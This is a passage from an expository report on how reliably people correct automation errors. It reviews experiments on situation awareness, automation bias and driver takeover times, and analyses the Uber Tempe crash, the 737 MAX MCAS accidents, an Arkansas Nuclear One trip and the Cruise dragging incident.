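The formula for remaining harm includes r, the share of a machine's errors that a person corrects in time. Psychologists study what affects r by having people work with automation and then making it fail. Many of their experiments also measure situation awareness, which is how well someone knows what a system is doing and what will probably happen next.

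In an early experiment, published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules learned from human experts. They varied how much of the decision the program made. When the program failed, participants who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide. Awareness was generally poorer at higher levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had stopped working through the problem themselves. Someone watching a program pick a route may take in very little of the map they would have to study to pick the route themselves.

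Two extra seconds would rarely matter when the forklift takes a wrong turn, but they would matter a great deal when a person has only four seconds left to intervene.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found that with a higher degree of automation (DOA), their term for how much the machine does, people and machines together perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later defended this main finding.

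Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. Results that did not differ significantly counted as ties. A rank correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation came with better performance, and −1 means that every increase came with worse performance.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
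|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. A designer could take this as a strong reason to let software recommend actions but not decide on them.

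However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, according to the meta-analysis's results table, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey helped run both. The figure of −0.90 is therefore weak evidence for a general rule. Ranks also show how consistently performance fell but not by how much, so they can't be used to estimate whether r drops from 90% to 80% or to 20%.

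Other experiments give the boundary mixed support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision. But in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness was higher when the decision was automated. Automating the physical execution of the task hurt recovery.

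### Professional crews in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning had contrasted these mostly student-based studies with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators, which they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of three followed procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. They worked either manually or with software that took over part of the work at one of three levels.

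Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system, during which a valve stuck open. The plant then did not meet the conditions for the software's next step, so the software could not continue. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. A new disturbance and, later, an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system back into use. If the crew had not dealt with the stuck valve, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall quickly.

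Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, partly because a valve had failed rather than the software. The lumberjack effect concerns software that stops working or gives wrong advice. A crew that uses helpful software to manage a plant fault has no reason to do worse with more of it.

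They also objected to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the experimenters compared these with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

The study also had too few crews. With eight crews, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two levels only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. It could easily miss a smaller but dangerous effect. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, and that operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels.

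In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 94%, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). A small sample is therefore a less convincing explanation than it first seemed, although power depends on the effect size the researchers assume.

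The kind of failure seems a better explanation. When procedure software stops at a stuck valve, the crew can see from the interruption that something is wrong. If the software skipped a step and carried on, they would have to notice the error themselves. The nuclear result is useful evidence that trained crews can deal with a plant fault when their software stops, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would catch an error when the software keeps running.

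Expertise and realism may matter too, but the experiments can't separate their effects because the operators differed from the students in training, equipment and task. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has run three large experiments that included novices, followed by a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Comparing such experiments can show which findings from cheaper studies also hold for trained people.

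Realistic experiments alone do not settle the argument. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that high automation gave good performance with less workload, but reduced situation awareness. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied a realistic control task and found that workload fell as automation rose, even during disruptions. Performance also varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, which is valuable for safety because a safety case depends heavily on the slowest people.

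### How long drivers take to respond

Driving experiments measure takeovers in seconds, so their results are easier to use in a safety calculation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used simulators. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or the event that calls for action, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

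The overall mean was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had little reason to hurry. To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
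| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing or feeling the request, compared with only seeing it* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding the device mattered more than looking away from the road. A driver holding a phone or tablet has to put it down before taking the wheel, so watching films on a screen fixed in the car may be safer than watching them on a tablet.

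*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that individual takeover times could be much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In the studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was typically 1.123 times the median.

This ratio gives a rough estimate of how much response times vary. If they are lognormal, the mean divided by the median is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms. A ratio of 1.123 gives σ = 0.48, close to the 0.5 assumed for the invented forklift supervisors. The next table uses this σ with the overall mean of 2.72 seconds, and with a mean 1.33 seconds longer for drivers with a handheld device.

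| Time available | Too late, mean of 2.72 seconds | Too late, mean of 4.05 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 15% | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 1.4% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 1.7% |

A device that adds 1.33 seconds to drivers' mean response time makes them about six times as likely to miss a seven-second limit. ISO 26262 could still give drivers with and without the device the same controllability rating, C2, because between 90% and 99% of each group respond in time. Even that rating is generous, because drivers who start to brake or steer in time may still crash.

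These percentages are only a guide, because drivers take over faster in urgent situations. Mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones, so the table probably overstates how many drivers miss a four-second limit. However, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and reported that short time limits can lead to fast takeovers with poor control, partly because drivers overreact.

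Longer warnings help, even though drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that takeover time rises by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second of warning, which leaves 0.7 to 0.8 seconds of it for steering or braking. But Liang and colleagues found that very early requests can make outcomes worse, and drivers may treat them as false alarms.

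The review's examples also show that response times vary widely between people under the same conditions. Younger drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79 seconds), and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84 seconds). Another experiment found no significant difference between age groups, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. A manufacturer therefore can't deal with slow responses just by excluding older drivers.

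Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. This is not a good estimate of how quickly customers would take over, because the reports came from test programmes, in which drivers expect the car to make mistakes and are paid to watch the road.

### Missed faults and wrong answers

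Many machine errors come without a takeover request to alert the driver, so the person has to notice the error first. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how often people do. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered, managed fuel and watched an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed only about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about 82%.

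The participants could do the task, but they did it badly once the automation became predictable. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected faults well whether or not the automation's reliability changed. A supervisor watching one forklift may therefore have a much higher r than the same supervisor watching ten forklifts and answering a telephone, even if the software is identical.

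Automation bias can be just as damaging when someone checks every output. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45%. Since even the most experienced were usually wrong after a wrong suggestion, professional skill alone probably does not explain the encouraging nuclear result.

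Text from a language model can have a similar effect. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT available. All the physicians had already completed training in using AI. Half of them were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the physicians given only correct recommendations. If the three cases with errors account for the whole difference, accuracy on those cases was about 24 percentage points lower.

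The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that physicians can finish a course on AI and still accept some wrong advice. In both medical experiments, errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate in a product it had bought. If errors were rarer, clinicians would have less reason to stay suspicious, so r could be even lower.

A promising precaution for the radiologists is to record their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer, as the inspector of engine parts did in the example of EASA's principle for tools. They can still abandon that judgment afterwards, so the procedure needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending the case to a second reader.

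### Which remedies help

Driver monitoring is the most common remedy for inattention in cars. A camera or steering-wheel sensor checks for signs of attention, and the car reminds drivers who seem to have stopped supervising. The size of the problem is uncertain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation, while others did not.

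In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested attention reminders on a test track. Participants supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the automation did not brake. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

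At most 72% of these drivers avoided the collision, so r was well below the 90% that ISO 26262 requires for a C2 rating. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers had expected the car to handle the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the car's limits, which some drivers had received, did not solve the problem. Attention monitoring can still prevent crashes that happen because a driver is asleep or reading, but a safety case shouldn't count a driver as an effective safeguard just because a camera shows that their eyes are open.

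The evidence for better alerts is stronger. Drivers took over an average of 1.41 seconds sooner when they could hear or feel the request than when they could only see it. This gain is slightly larger than the delay caused by using a handheld device. If drivers have seven seconds to respond, a gain of that size could cut the share of late responses from about 8% to just over 1%. The estimate comes from only a few studies, but adding sound or vibration is inexpensive. Better alerts don't help when the car fails to detect an error, because it then makes no request.

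Displays can also show what the automation is doing, which designers call transparency. This could reveal a leak that a controller is masking, for example. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual plant components. A third experiment did not find this benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures. The paper therefore advises caution about applying the principle to more agent-like software.

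One possible reason is the amount of information the operator has to read. A display can show in a few words where a single valve is and why it is moving. When software is working through a 40-step procedure, the operator may need to know which steps it has finished, which conditions it checked and what it will do next. In an emergency, the operator may not have time to read all of that.

There is good evidence that a period of manual control helps people detect automation failures afterwards, at least within a single session. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy used another flight simulation with automated engine monitoring. For the first 40 minutes, all groups detected few automation failures. Some participants then monitored the engine themselves for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they detected significantly more failures than people who had used the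 automation throughout.

This experiment also tested adaptive automation, which changes the level of automation during use. One version gave the task back to everyone at a fixed time, and another only to participants who were monitoring poorly. Both worked, but the second version returns control when the operator seems inattentive and so isn't ready for it. The simpler, scheduled version may be better for safety-critical work, since designers can test every change of control in advance and the operator knows when it will happen.

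Manual practice also exposes people to the hazards of manual work. A forklift operator can practise in an empty aisle, but a driver who practises on a motorway is as likely to crash as any other driver. For reactors and aircraft, a simulator avoids these hazards and can include failures that nobody would cause on purpose in real equipment.

Liang and colleagues propose a different kind of adaptation, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a margin. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would get an earlier takeover request than one already watching the road. They call the approach promising but say it needs further research. The distance at which the car can recognise a hazard also limits the warning time. At 30 metres per second, a 10-second warning requires the car to recognise the hazard 300 metres away. If an obstacle becomes visible only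 120 metres ahead, the driver gets at most four seconds, even if the car predicts they need longer.

Among these remedies, audible or tactile alerts have the clearest measured benefit for takeovers, and short periods of manual control have the clearest measured benefit for noticing silent failures. The evidence for transparent displays varies by task. Reminders improve where people look, but people still did not intervene often enough to be relied on as protection against a deadly hazard.

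### What a simulator session leaves out

Participants typically know that a takeover is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person took over nine times, and each request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used the same timing in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to respond and could watch a countdown.

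Experiments that measure each person several times under controlled conditions are sensible for comparing alerts or tasks. They are much less suitable for predicting how a customer will respond to the first takeover request in six months. Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster the second time. If a driver takes 3.7 seconds for the first takeover and 2.7 seconds for each of the next eight, the average is 2.8 seconds, but the first response best represents ordinary use.

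Few experiments can show how readiness to take over changes over a long period. Zhang and colleagues could not consider how long the automation had been driving before each takeover because many papers did not report it. Even the 30 minutes in Victor's experiment is short compared with a year of commuting. Someone who has used a system without trouble for months may trust it more, have less practice and be more willing to pick up a phone. Participants may also be less careful in a simulator than on a road because a simulated crash hurts nobody.

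The studies in the meta-analysis were also limited by sample size, averaging about 35 participants each. If all 35 took over successfully, the experimenters could be 95% confident only that at least 92% of similar drivers would do so. That might support a C2 rating but not C1. Repeated takeovers by the same 35 people wouldn't add evidence about first takeovers, because each driver has only one.

Laboratory researchers can't practically wait for automation to fail naturally. If it makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, there is about a 3% chance that any of 35 people who each drive for an hour will see one. Researchers therefore have to stage errors, usually simple ones. In 2024 Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez classified the failures in 93 driving studies and found that only two studies staged what other researchers call a systemic failure, such as automation that keeps working as designed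 in conditions it was not designed for.

Failures of that kind may be the hardest for people to correct. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that the risk is probably greatest when several factors combine unexpectedly, as when two faults make automation behave unpredictably. They want designers to search for such combinations, including missing or misleading sensor readings and situations that the written procedures don't cover. Experimenters could then test trained operators on those combinations, instead of on takeover requests announced by a tone.

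## Accident investigations in which human intervention was assumed

Accident investigators can compare what designers expected people to do with what they actually did. Unlike most participants in experiments, people at work rarely know beforehand that the automation will fail. The four investigated cases in this section involve a test car, an airliner, a nuclear reactor and a driverless taxi.

### Tempe, 2018: a test car that left emergencies to its operator

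On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving while one operator supervised from behind the wheel. Uber intended the system to operate at SAE level 4, at which nobody has to take over, but during testing safety depended on constant supervision, as in a level 2 car.

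In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
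| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stand still or stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
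| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore had no record of a person walking steadily towards the car's lane, although the car's sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds.

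The software was designed to wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or changing the braking very abruptly. The wait gave the software time to recheck the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the wait began. Afterwards it would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision, and not just to make the impact less severe.

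Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for hazards that didn't exist. This was reasonable, because a car that stops for no reason can cause a crash. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. But the delay in braking left the emergency to a person who had to notice it without help.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the collision, with the pedestrian 243 feet ahead and clearly visible. The Board estimated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped short of her. This estimate looks cautious, because at 0.92 g, the braking that police measured at the site, the car needed about 73 feet to stop. That leaves 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, before braking had to begin.

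Even 2.6 seconds leaves little time to take over. Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.25 seconds in very urgent simulated situations. If individual times vary as much as in the earlier calculation, about 46% of drivers would respond within 1.9 seconds and about 70% within 2.6 seconds. An operator already watching the road might respond faster, and slowing the car without stopping it might have given the pedestrian time to get out of the way. Still, even an operator who did everything right would have been a much less reliable safeguard than Uber's design required.

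The operator of the Uber car was streaming a television show. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times, so there was little to keep her alert. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

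The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down greatly.

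The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Its recommendations were mostly about management. It called for a full safety management system at Uber and government review of each developer's plan for inattentive operators.

By then Uber had started leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. It had also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

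### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: pilots as the backup for a faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

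MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. A single grade for the whole aircraft would therefore have classed these flights as manual, even though one function could move a powerful control surface without anyone's approval. Grading each function separately, as in MIL-STD-882E, would have identified that function.

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), in making this classification Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser move, correct it at once with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The procedure includes setting two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance permitted these assumptions.

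Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate a cause. In service, the cause could be a faulty angle sensor, which also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Airline crews therefore had to pick out the stabiliser problem from several others, which the test pilots did not have to do. As with dust in the warehouse, the fault that caused the machine's error also made the person's job harder.

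Three crews encountered the fault:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots corrected several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cut-out, turned them back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew finished the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.
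- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, the crew set the switches to cut-out after the second movement. The nose was still heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the power was back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots had minutes to respond, far longer than Uber's operator, but if the faulty reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they stopped trimming. The second Lion Air crew successfully countered these movements about 20 times but did not remove the cause. They would have scored very well until shortly before the crash on a test that counted only whether pilots countered each movement.

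According to Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the pilots' responses had differed from what Boeing and the FAA expected. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can produce, then improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and require displays that direct crews to the most urgent action. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft records that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

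The first official response to the Lion Air crash was aimed at pilots. In November 2018 the FAA expanded the runaway-stabiliser procedure, described the likely symptoms and told crews to leave the stabiliser trim switches in the cut-out position. Four months later the Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches and still lost control, which is strong evidence that better instructions were not enough.

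Boeing then redesigned MCAS, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. The new version compares both angle sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column. The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison alone would have prevented the activations. The limit on movement protects a crew that never works out what is wrong. The FAA also required new simulator training, so the safety case still relied on pilots, but their task was much easier.

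### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2010: a control that was still automatic

In the reactor incident that Mascherona and colleagues cited, the control system worked as designed, but in an automatic mode that the staff thought they had switched off. On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One was running at about 20% power after refuelling. Its neutron detectors showed about 30%, so technicians had to recalibrate them. The control system uses those readings to position the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction when inserted into the core. The procedure therefore required an operator to switch two controls to manual before the recalibration, including the one that moves the rods.

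Entergy's *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010), the operating company's account, describes how the switch to manual control failed. The lead technician said, "we are ready to place the ICS (Integrated Control System) to manual," instead of reading out the step as written. The control room operator replied that it was in manual. Only one of the two controls was in manual; the rod control was still automatic, and no colleague checked it.

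When a technician turned a test switch, the control system detected a large gap between its power setting and its power reading, and it withdrew rods for 38 seconds. Indicated power rose from 30% to 49.55%, close to the 50% limit that NRC (2010) gave for an automatic shutdown. One protection channel tripped on high power and another on high coolant pressure, which was enough to shut down the reactor because only two of the four channels had to trip. All the rods went in, and Entergy judged the risk insignificant.

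The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included the incident in Information Notice 2011-02, dated 31 January 2011 (NRC, *Information Notices*). According to an October 2010 draft that Beaulieu sent to a colleague for comment (*IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, 2010), events moved too fast for operators to finish diagnosing the rod withdrawal and begin to correct it.

This case corrects the invented response curve, on which almost everyone responds within 14 seconds, because the curve describes people who know what response is needed. These operators had just confirmed that the system was in manual, so they probably had to abandon that belief before they could act. Thirty-eight seconds can be too short when an error contradicts what the operator has been told.

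The draft attributes the incident to a missed procedure step, miscommunication, the lack of a briefing and weak supervision. Entergy listed meetings, a pause in work, extra oversight in the control room, interim guidance and training as remedies. These were also aimed at people, and none changed the equipment.

An interlock that disabled the test switch unless the rod control was in manual would not depend on what anyone said. Technicians normally did this calibration twice a week, or about 104 times a year. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the lowest figure in the Air Force test centre's range for human error, the step would go wrong about once a decade. That rate may be acceptable when an independent system shuts the reactor down, but it would be far too high if the operators were the last line of defence.

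### San Francisco, 2023: a driverless taxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which can be sensible after a minor collision. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

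The taxi operated at SAE level 4, so its design did not rely on anyone to take over the driving. Cruise's remote staff could speak to passengers and, when the car signaled for help, give it guidance, such as a way around an obstruction. They did not steer or brake it.

A remote employee would have had very little time to stop the taxi in any case. A car travelling at a steady 7 mph covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and one that averages half that speed takes four. The employee would have had to be watching already, realise that someone was underneath, and have a stop command that took effect almost immediately. Outward-facing cameras are also badly placed to show a person beneath the car.

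Remote staff could have been useful once the taxi had stopped, because the decision to move it again could wait, like the forklift's choice of route. It could have stayed still until a person had checked the scene or help had arrived. The main fault was in the fallback, which is supposed to make human intervention unnecessary in a level 4 system. IMO's code for autonomous ships addresses the same danger by requiring that a fallback state not create an intolerable risk.

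In November 2023 Cruise made a machine-centred change by recalling 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. Much of the official criticism, however, concerned the company's conduct. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the company had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging.

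### Assumed and real chances to intervene

| Case | Level of autonomy | Intervention assumed | Time available | Outcome | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Intended level 4, supervised during tests | The operator notices a hazard and brakes | About 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | One death | Management, staffing and attention monitoring, plus automatic braking |
| 737 MAX | Manual flight with one automatic function | Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and cut its power | Minutes, with new movements five seconds after each correction | 346 deaths | Training and procedures, then limits on MCAS |
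| Arkansas | Automatic rod control that staff believed was manual | An operator switches to manual and a colleague checks | 38 seconds after the rods began to move | Automatic shutdown, no injuries | Supervision, procedures and training |
| San Francisco | Level 4, nobody on board | None while the car was moving | A few seconds | One serious injury | Software that keeps the car still |

The stated category matched people's actual ability to intervene only in San Francisco, where nobody was expected or able to take control. The taxi was still unsafe, because all the protection had to come from the machine and Cruise's fallback was not good enough.

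In the other three cases, people had a real role but less chance of performing it than the design assumed. Uber's operator was officially on the loop but was looking elsewhere for five of the last six seconds. The 737 pilots had the right switches but couldn't clearly diagnose the fault. At Arkansas, the crew was wrong about the control mode. These problems can't be identified from a label fixed at the design stage. A safety case would need evidence of how attentive operators are on ordinary shifts, how crews perform when facing every alert that a fault produces, and which position a switch is actually in.

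More time would have solved only part of the problem. The Tempe operator had the least time and the 737 pilots had the most, yet both interventions failed. A person has to work out what is wrong before they can correct it, and this takes up much of the intervention time when the display is misleading or the situation contradicts what they believe. An engineer who measures only reaction time will therefore overestimate r.

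Of the four cases, only the one in which an independent automatic stop worked had no injuries. Uber had switched off a comparable protection, and the original MCAS lacked a limit that would have kept the aircraft controllable. Four cases can't prove a general rule, but they support Bainbridge's advice to provide an automatic response where a failure develops too quickly for people. Judging by the 737 case, slower failures may also need one if they are hard to recognise.

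### Blame and the person nearest the controls

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame the wrong part of a human-machine system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, even if they had little control over the machine, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

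The Tempe crash fits part of this argument. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The Board, which does not assign legal blame, listed her inattention first in its statement of probable cause. It also wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If that is true, Uber could have expected some operators to stop watching, and the 18 violations Uber found gave it direct evidence of this.

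It is fair to blame the operator. She had training, a clear rule against using a phone and a good view of the road, and she chose to watch a show. But a more conscientious operator would not have made the system safe, because it would still have depended on one person staying alert on a familiar loop.

Arkansas is a clearer example. The full title of Entergy's report attributes the shutdown to "Inadequate Procedure Use and Adherence and Workers Acting Independently". The workers did depart from the procedure, but the plant also allowed a technician to feed a misleading signal to an automatic rod controller after one ambiguous exchange, and the root-cause section doesn't discuss that.

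A dispute over another event in the same NRC notice shows how such omissions can happen. *Non-Concurrence Process* records an objection by Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, to the account of a 2003 shutdown at the Callaway plant. Criscione wanted the notice to address whether operators had noticed that the reactor was no longer sustaining a chain reaction and, if they hadn't, whether their instruments had contributed. NRC staff answered that the relevant information was what operators did, not what they thought, and that the role of the instruments was speculative. Although it is sensible to leave out speculation, investigators who record only actions will tend to recommend better actions, because they have little evidence about why the wrong ones seemed right.

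By contrast, the Board's report on the 737 MAX concentrated on Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's guidance rather than the pilots' mistakes. In San Francisco there was no operator in the car to blame, and attention turned to the hit-and-run driver and to Cruise. Elish's argument is therefore a useful warning about investigations, but it does not always hold. It suggests that a safety case should ask what the designers would have to change if the operator had been competent and careful. In the Tempe, 737 and Arkansas cases, they would have to change quite a lot.

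### The interventions that nobody investigates

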